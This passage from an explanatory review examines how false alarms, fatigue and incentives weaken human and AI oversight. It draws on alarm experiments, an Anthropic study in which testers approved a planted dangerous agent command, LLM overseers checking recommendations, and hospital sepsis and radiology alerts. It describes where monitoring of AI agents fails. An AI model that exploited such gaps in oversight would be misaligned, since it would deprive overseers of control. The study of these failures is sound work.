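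Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, so real dangers caused most of the reviewer's fatigue, which limits what the result shows about false alarms. The 10,000-case example is a better test of their effect. Suppose the reviewer works five days a week, has a capacity of 25 flags a day, recovers fully overnight and takes each day's flags in random order. The strict threshold gives her 23 flags a day, so she never tires and finds 14.5 dangers a week. A threshold that fills her 40 hours gives her 48 flags a day, but she then misses about 11 percent of the dangers she looks at and again finds 14.5 a week. The best threshold gives her about 34 flags a day, but she still finds only 15.2 dangers a week. If she managed to rush through all 517 flags from the lenient threshold, she would find fewer than 10.

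The order in which the reviewer sees the flags also matters. In Turan's formula, later checks never make earlier ones worse. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, extra escalations at the end of the day could only add to the dangers she caught. So the inverted U depends on harmless requests arriving before dangerous ones. This is likely when live agents ask for permission, but easier to avoid when someone can sort a backlog.

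Turan takes the main ideas from research on "learning to defer", which trains AI systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to pass to a person. Many earlier methods sent each case to whoever was most likely to judge it correctly. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a method sends every case to one expert if that person is better than everyone else at everything. Their alternative, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then finds the best assignment for a whole batch within each person's workload limit.

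They tested DeCCaF on simulated applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the scenarios with fewer alerts, only about one alert in nine was real fraud. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 percent on average compared with simpler methods. The simulation limited how many alerts the analysts could review, but it did not model fatigue, since their error rates did not change with their workload.

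*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) added fatigue to these models with a system called FALCON. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the cases the expert has handled, and its training adds a penalty for sending the expert too many. The penalty rises whenever the workload exceeds its limit, which makes it a shadow price found by trial and error. FALCON was compared with other methods on a set of everyday images, with every method trained on the fatigue pattern being tested. Its average accuracy across different workloads beat the best rival's by less than one point when the expert hardly tired and by five points when the expert tired quickly.

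Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from real people, in which the share of cases that readers of breast X-rays correctly recalled fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. This decline is far gentler than in Turan's formula, where a reviewer with a capacity of 25 goes from perfect to 20 percent within 65 readings. If performance declines steadily and as gently as the X-ray readers' did, the inverted U disappears from the 10,000-case example, and the reviewer does best to check as many flags as she has time for. Approving an agent's requests may well tire people faster than reading X-rays, but finding out how much faster requires measuring catch rates over a session.

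### When there is too little to find

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School raised almost the opposite worry in 2025. They argue that vigilance becomes more expensive to sustain as AI errors become rarer, and they call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

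*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches a wrong output with probability q(e), so the final result is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). If she earns R for each correct result, extra effort raises her expected pay at a rate of R × p × q′(e). She makes that effort only if the extra pay is worth it to her. When p is tiny, so is the gain, because the result would almost certainly have been right anyway.

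In the simplest case, where q(e) = e and effort costs her e²/2, she chooses e = R × p. To keep her effort at 0.8, her employer must pay 8 per correct result when the AI is wrong one time in ten, 80 when it is wrong one time in a hundred, and 800 for one time in a thousand. Yin and colleagues prove that pay proportional to accuracy must always grow at least as fast as 1/p. Pay must also grow under more elaborate schemes based only on accuracy, although the proven minimum for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

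Rising costs don't always mean less safety. As the AI improves, the final error rate can rise at first and then fall. If the employer in this example keeps R at 8 and the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, the reviewer's effort halves and the final error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. At a 1 percent AI error rate, she makes almost no effort, but the final error rate is 0.9 percent.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI rarely fails by itself. But planted errors also take up attention. If 5 percent of the reviewer's 240 weekly checks are planted, she spends two hours a week on them. The model also assumes that she cares only about pay and effort, which poorly describes a nurse or a volunteer who maintains free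 software.

The fatigue model and the Wharton model can both be right because they depend on different quantities. Turan's reviewer tires as the number of checks grows, while the Wharton reviewer makes less effort as the share of checks that find anything shrinks. Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold helps with both, because the reviewer has 114 flags to check instead of 517, and about 13 percent of them are real instead of 3.5 percent. If a company makes its agents more reliable but still has her check 240 outputs a week, her workload stays the same but she finds less. A flood of false alarms gives her a lot to check and very little to find, and she could dismiss every flag from the lenient threshold unread and be right 96.5 percent of the time.

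Some experiments support the idea that people make less effort when AI seems reliable. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* discusses a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a more accurate AI reportedly spent less time and effort on each résumé than recruiters whose AI was right 75 percent of the time. Even the better AI's errors were probably far more common than the rare failures that concern Bastani and Cachon. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy they identified automates the confident cases and sends the uncertain ones to people, so reviewers have fewer cases to check and errors are more common among them. The Wharton article similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably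 weak at others, so that people know where to look. When dangers are rare, the risk of such a policy is that nobody reviews the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

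## Experiments on false alarms and attention

Experiments can measure how quickly a reviewer tires, which Turan had to assume, and how sceptical she becomes after hundreds of false alarms, which signal detection theory cannot predict. The older experiments come from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and they used simple alarms instead of AI. Their strength is that the experimenter decides how many alarms are false and can measure how much other work people do in the meantime.

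### The cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied in the laboratory how false alarms weaken people's responses to later warnings, and described the work in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one set-up, three successive warnings came before a shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective action as separate responses, since a person may still feel alarmed by a warning after she stops acting on it.

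How often people respond to an alarm depends on how often it is genuine. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, Bliss (1993) found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm also changed response rates modestly.

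Probability matching works badly for someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and she answers 25 at random, she will answer about six real alarms and 19 false ones, and miss about 19 real ones, or three-quarters of the dangers. She will handle about 62 alarms correctly, compared with 75 if she ignored them all.

False alarms also slow people down. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how fast people reacted to warnings with different predictive values. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were quick when at least 39 percent of warnings were genuine, but slow when only 25 percent were. A detector of rare dangers can easily have a predictive value of 3.5 percent, as in the 10,000-case example, far below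 any in these two experiments.

### Ignoring alarms or checking them

In those early studies, a student who ignored an alarm lost little. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants to find out what changes when people can check an alarm before they act. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, using mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system screened containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80 percent of faulty containers and 40 percent of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were genuine ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

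In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was genuine. They responded to almost all alarms when 70 or 90 percent were genuine, but when only 10 percent were, they responded to about 16 percent by the second half of the session. The detector was equally good in every group, so rarer faults were enough to make people stop responding to most alarms.

Individual responses varied widely around the averages. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The experiment penalised a missed fault and a needless response equally, so students earned the most money by ignoring an alarm that was usually wrong. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering chemicals, and the groups with unreliable alarms did send more orders. People with a low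 response rate may therefore have correctly judged that the alarm isn't worth their time, rather than become careless. Ignoring alarms becomes dangerous when a missed fault does far more harm than the experiment's penalty.

The second experiment, with 80 students, added a button for checking whether an alarm was genuine. A check took about eight seconds, was always accurate, and stopped all other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98 percent. When 70 percent of alarms were genuine, they made the right decision on only 82 percent, because they trusted more alarms without checking.

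This checking took time from the other task. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, students sent an average of 60.5 orders, 19 percent fewer than the 74.7 sent by the same groups in the first experiment. This is one of the few direct measurements of displacement. The size of the drop is plausible, because the alarm's error rates in the group with the fewest faults imply about 38 false alarms for every 100 containers, and checking them all would take about five minutes of a roughly 13-minute session.

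However, the comparison is between two experiments with different students, not between randomly assigned groups in the same experiment. In the second experiment, students who received mostly false alarms did not send significantly fewer orders than those who received mostly genuine ones. This may be because the groups with more genuine alarms also received more alarms in total.

Manzey and colleagues then tried to discourage checking. Making each check take 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before, had little effect on a third group of 60 students. Adding another task, so that a fourth group of 60 had three to do at once, had more effect. Students again began to ignore alarms when only 10 percent were genuine, and three of the 12 in that condition ignored more than nine in ten alarms. When 30 percent were genuine, most students still checked.

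So the same false alarms can lead to displacement or to desensitisation, depending on how busy people are. People with time to spare check the alarms and their other work suffers, while overloaded people stop checking and may miss a real fault. The checks in these experiments were also unusually easy. Few flags from an AI advisor can be settled in eight seconds, and even a careful check of a reported software flaw can reach the wrong answer.

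### False alarms compared with misses

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people can deal with the extra false alarms that a low threshold produces, as designers may assume. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures.

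| Alarm | d′ for detecting failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| No misses, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| No false alarms, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The third group heard an alarm at every failure, but they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with no alarm, and took more than twice as long to respond. They agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

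They also steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even in the seconds before any alarm had sounded. This is odd, because their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system. If so, false alarms also use up attention in the quiet periods between them, and an organisation that counts only the minutes spent on each one will underestimate the loss. Manzey and colleagues saw no such effect in the chemical plant, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it.

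In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used simulated baggage screening to test whether people prefer an aid that raises alarms as readily as they do. They found no such preference.

Eye tracking shows the delay more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched the aircraft's gauges for ten failures. Every group caught every failure when the pilots had little else to do, but the groups differed when a failure came while they were inspecting a target.

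| Alarm | Failures detected when busy | Time from failure or alert to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4 seconds |

Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took almost as long to look as pilots with no alarm. After looking, they spent about 7.5 seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group checking that the failure was real. They detected fewer than half as many failures as unaided pilots, so false alarms led to missed dangers, at least in a simulator.

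The 42 percent is a rough figure, since each group had about ten pilots and the whole session contained only ten failures. The alarm also sounded falsely only three times, and Wickens and colleagues had told the pilots beforehand which kind of error to expect, so much of the distrust may have come from that briefing rather than from experience. By contrast, the alarm in the joystick experiment sounded falsely in 80 percent of normal trials, but failures were so common that 56 percent of its alarms were genuine.

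People who choose warning systems may not foresee these effects. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov et al. (2026) asked participants in a paid experiment how much they would pay for warnings of varying quality. Participants offered too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. When the danger was unlikely, their offers did not fall enough to account for the higher cost of false alarms.

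### Misleading marks on medical images

A test for misdirection needs images in which the computer marks one place and an unmarked lesion is in another. Bin Zheng and colleagues ran such a test with breast X-rays in 2001. When they made the computer's marks less accurate, radiologists missed more of the unmarked lesions. In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched artificial images for a hidden target. People who had computer marks looked at less of the image than people who had none, and in one of two experiments they also missed more of the unmarked targets.

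Neither result isolates the effect of a false mark, since a reader may also neglect the rest of an image because she trusts the computer to have marked everything important. To separate this automation bias from misdirection, researchers would need to compare images that differ only in whether they contain a false mark.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, examined how radiologists judge the falsely marked spot itself. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst and cause severe bleeding. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they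 gave the falsely marked spots a 1.

| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Only the trainees' change was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up scan 21 times out of 30 when they saw a false mark, compared with nine times when they saw the same spots unmarked. These extra scans create work for other people. The AI saved each trainee about 64 seconds per scan, or 64 minutes over the group's 60 readings. Reading the 12 extra scans at the trainees' AI-assisted speed would take about 33 minutes, about half the time saved, and each scan would also require a scanner and some of a patient's time.

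The trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found 69 percent of aneurysms without it and all of them with it, so the results don't support having them work alone. Across all nine readers, detection rose from 88 to 97 percent and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

Each group had only three readers, so the contrast between trainees and specialists may partly reflect the individuals who took part. Kim and colleagues also encouraged trust in the AI by first showing the readers five correct AI findings and then telling them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Experienced readers may judge a false alarm correctly and still spend time on it. Two of the radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

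### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment closest to current oversight of AI agents. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had normally approved its actions one at a time through permission prompts. In auto mode, an AI system that classifies actions as safe or unsafe makes most of these decisions for them.

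Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

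| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If either one could have stopped a command, the attention of more than a thousand testers would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a relative drop of about 70 percent. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Models of reviewer fatigue have lacked this kind of measurement. Zhang and colleagues' fatigue model used the decline of breast X-ray readers, whose performance fell by only 15 percent over 100 readings.

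The experiment did not test whether needless prompts caused the drop by wearing people out. No group saw fewer harmless prompts over the same period, so tiredness, boredom, habit and false alarms are all possible causes. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the drop reflects a comparison between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve everything from the start. Even testers who met the dangerous command early in the session let through five out of six, so most of the failure was there before a long run of prompts could have caused it.

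A likely reason is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they may have treated the prompts as a formality. A developer whose own database is at risk might do better, although a deadline would also compete for her attention. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default, which is a reason for others to repeat the study. Still, small choices in the analysis can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

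The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused in the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent. If the testers refused 3 percent of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users generally do, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning that they would have had some ability to recognise danger but would have needed very strong evidence before refusing. Without the real refusal figures, nobody can tell whether the later drop to 5 percent came from a lower d′ or a higher criterion.

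To isolate the effect of false alarms, an experimenter could have two groups work for the same length of time, give one group ten harmless prompts and the other a hundred, and plant the dangerous command at a random point.

### When the reviewer looks carefully and is still wrong

The face-matching experiment that Edakoth, Howard and their co-authors published in October 2026 put little pressure on reviewers' attention. The 801 reviewers had no time limit, and most judged all 12 pairs of photographs within ten minutes. They wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches from the loosest machine threshold in the study and 21 percent of those from the strictest. Even at the strictest threshold, these untrained reviewers caught about four in five of the machine's errors, and so did far better than the testers approving commands.

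The reviewers also erred in the other direction, correctly identifying two photographs of the same person as a match only 67 percent of the time. That figure understates how well they would do on typical cases, because Edakoth and colleagues picked the genuine pairs that the algorithms had scored lowest and counted "not sure" as "different". Still, a reviewer who removes most false alarms may also reject many correct flags, and counting only the false alarms she caught would not reveal this.

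How much a reviewer can help also depends on which algorithm's mistakes she is checking. The four face recognition algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the strictest setting the reviewers' d′ ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's false matches to 1.44 for another's. An agency that considered only accuracy could choose the algorithm whose errors people are least able to catch. The experiment did not vary how many false matches people saw, so it measures how hard they are to check, not how a long run of false alarms affects reviewers.

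Giving a case to a second person doesn't fully solve this. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. On the ten datasets described earlier, this procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

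Almost all of the gain came from accepting AI answers that were right. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who had received the wrong advice directly. People often get the same cases wrong as an AI does, so a second independent opinion is least useful when the AI is wrong. For rare dangers, the procedure also requires someone to judge every case from scratch, which is the work an AI advisor should save.

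### AI overseers that raise more false alarms

If people miss so much, an organisation may prefer to have one AI check another and send a person only the doubtful cases. The September 2026 experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* shows how a small change can fill that person's queue. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and customer reviews that revealed the problem were always visible. The experimenters varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checking, from nothing to a detailed account of each step.

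A long, confident account made the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, a detailed account cut misses from 1.4 percent to zero but raised false alarms from 39 to 60 percent. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the overseers would catch seven more errors but wrongly reject 105 more sound recommendations. The detailed account is therefore worth having only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

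That ratio depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 percent of recommendations were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, the detailed account would prevent one miss for roughly every 1,500 extra false alarms.

Only some of the five models had this problem. With the most elaborate account, Alibaba's Qwen model rejected 96 percent of sound recommendations, up from 58 percent with no account, while the rates for two Anthropic models rose by only 8 and 11 points. One simple fix, labelling each review with the name of its restaurant, cut Qwen's rate from 96 to 65 percent. But Qwen reported almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so people could not use its confidence to decide which rejections to check first.

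The experiment had no human overseers, so the burden on human reviewers is an inference from the number of false alarms. The experiment was also unlikely to show a benefit from suspicion, because the evidence was always visible and the models missed almost nothing to begin with. Suspicion might help an overseer find more errors when the errors are better hidden.

### From simulated dangers to real ones

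Experiments best support the middle two of the four steps from a wrong flag to a missed danger, in which a false alarm takes time or vigilance and leaves less for something else. The drone simulation covers the last step, but only with simulated failures and about ten pilots per group. In the chemical plant, people neglected ordering supplies, a task that held no dangers for them to miss.

Rare dangers are also hard to study. At the base rate in the 10,000-case example, a participant doing 30-second trials like those in the joystick experiment would work for about four hours before seeing a real danger. Experimenters therefore either make dangers common or, as Anthropic did, plant one per person and recruit a thousand people. Neither approach shows how someone behaves after months with an alarm that is almost never right. Professionals might become more dismissive of alarms than students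 do in an hour, or they might learn to recognise typical false alarms and dismiss them quickly and correctly.

Accidents would be more direct evidence of harm. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions, although other causes are possible.

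## Measurements from hospitals

Hospital records show AI alerts in use on real patients, at real base rates and over years, which laboratory experiments can't do. The records are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because nobody controls how many alarms are false or how busy the staff are when one arrives. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages the organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning.

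### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a rebuilt second version in 2022. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's medical record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider treating the patient for sepsis. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

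*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 adult visits to four US health systems. About 3.3 percent of the visits involved sepsis. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92, which is good, but the AUROC, like d′, does not depend on how rare the danger is.

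To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. They calculated the PPV in two ways. The first was to count each visit once and check whether the patient developed sepsis at any time after the first high score. The second was to count every high score separately and check whether sepsis began within the next four hours.

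| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV per visit | PPV per score, four hours | NNE per score, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 2% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 2% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 4% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 2% | 43 |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its PPV per visit was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

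Even the 60 percent figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught only about 42 percent.

Version 2 is still a clear improvement over version 1, which had a PPV per visit of only 7 to 14 percent at the same four systems and the same 60 percent. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Alerts appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6 percent. The alerts could also come too late to be useful. Among patients who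 had both sepsis and an alert, half got the alert after the sepsis had begun.

A late alert like this is hard to classify because the patient does have sepsis, but the alert takes attention from staff who may already be giving antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it may sometimes have detected little more than a doctor's own suspicion. When version 2 detected a case, by contrast, its first high score typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered any test or drug that suggested they suspected sepsis.

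### Counting patients and counting scores

PPVs of 20 percent and 2 percent are both correct for the same model at MetroHealth, although they describe very different workloads. They differ partly because the model scores each patient repeatedly. A ward of 25 patients generates 1,200 scores in a 12-hour shift. At Michigan's average rate, about 48 of these would be false alarms, but a single patient whose score stayed high all shift could account for all 48. Counting by visit would record that patient as one false alarm.

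The deadline matters more than whether each score is counted separately. If a patient's score first rises at noon and sepsis begins at midnight, the noon score is right when sepsis can begin at any time during the visit, but wrong when it must begin within four hours. Wong and colleagues calculated the PPV of individual scores with no deadline except the end of the hospital stay, and found 13 to 26 percent, the same range as for visits. Counting each score separately made a large difference only at Emory, where the PPV without a deadline was 14 percent per score and 25 percent per visit.

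The figure that best matches a nurse's experience depends on what she has to do when she gets an alert. If she has to put the patient on a list for closer observation, the figure per visit is a fair guide. If she has to decide whether the patient needs treatment now, the four-hour figure is closer, because a nurse who examines the patient at noon will probably find nothing to treat. She won't usually see an alert for every high score, since many hospitals temporarily mute repeated alerts. Muting for eight hours would reduce the 48 high scores from one patient to two alerts.

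Muting has a drawback, according to a second validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In it, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. Counted by patient, version 2 had a PPV of 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked each patient every hour, using the highest score from the past two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight, the PPV fell to 4 percent, or about 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

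When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, which silences the alert that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting and found far fewer alerts but still a low PPV. A hospital that mutes alerts to protect its nurses' attention may therefore miss more cases of sepsis without knowing how many.

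Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version of the model, and tuning it to local patients would probably have improved the results. All four systems in the larger study had tuned theirs. But the larger study may overstate the model's accuracy. Its definition of sepsis requires staff to have ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), and an alert can prompt them to order both. A false alarm could then be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after version 2 arrived, so this effect was probably small, although version 1 had already been prompting staff.

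These studies show that most sepsis alerts are false, however they are counted, but they didn't measure how long staff spent on the alerts. In Boston, the model ran silently, so staff never saw its alerts and spent no time on them.

### Reading time for brain scans

Radiologists in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national teleradiology programme read scans sent from hospitals elsewhere. The programme introduced an AI tool that flags possible bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) reports the radiologists' reading times before and after the tool was introduced.

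The study covered 61,704 scans from the 14 months after the tool was introduced. The tool was right on 91.7 percent of the scans it could process and found 75.6 percent of bleeds. Of the scans it flagged, 21.1 percent showed a bleed. Because only 2.7 percent of all scans showed a bleed, a tool that never flagged anything would have been right more often, on 97.3 percent of scans.

| Type of scan | Scans | Average reading time |
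|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before the AI | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s |
| No bleed, AI raised no flag | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed, AI raised a false flag | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleed, AI flagged it | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed, AI missed it | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

Radiologists spent about a minute longer, or 12 percent more time, on a scan the AI tool had falsely flagged than on an unflagged one. Del Gaizo and colleagues conclude that when radiologists read many scans and few show bleeds, the lost time may outweigh the tool's benefits.

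The AI may not have caused all of that minute. According to the team's data record, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, the false flags included scans with image artefacts, calcium deposits, tissue that had died after a stroke, and changes left by surgery. Radiologists would probably read such scans slowly even without a flag. Comparing them with scans from before the AI was introduced doesn't solve this, because that group includes all the easy scans too. A better test would be to run the AI on the old scans and check how long radiologists had taken to read the ones it flags. The same doubt applies to the 49 seconds that a correct flag appears to save, since the bleeds that the AI missed may have been harder to see.

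If the measurements are accurate, the false flags took up about 77 hours of radiologists' time in 14 months, or just under 1 percent of the time they spent reading scans without a bleed. This suggests that the flags did divert attention, but not much. The radiologists were going to read every scan anyway, and a flag only made them look a little longer. A sepsis alert can take up much more time, because it may send a nurse to a patient she had no other reason to visit.

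An AI triage tool saved little time. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* compared radiologists working with and without the tool, which is meant to bring urgent scans to their attention sooner. Reports on scans with a bleed took 149.9 minutes on average with the AI and 147.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy was also about the same. Radiologists wrongly reported bleeding slightly more often with the AI, on 0.7 percent of scans without a bleed compared with 0.2 percent, and each of those errors creates work for someone else.

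### Slower responses after many alarms

The best-known hospital evidence for desensitisation comes from bedside monitors, which contain no AI and sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a fixed limit. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues placed up to six video cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours. Reviewers used the recordings to judge whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it led to an intervention or consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 12.9 percent of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1 percent on the general ward.

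The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped the response times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
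| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

These are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw data for the ward, the median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 alarms and 9.8 minutes after a handful, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 alarms, compared with at least 18 after a handful. So the nurses answered many alarms as quickly as usual but left others for much longer.

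Bonafide and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with alarm fatigue, because their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms may respond slowly because she is busy with another child. She may also have good reason to wait if she has already been in the room five times and found her patient well.

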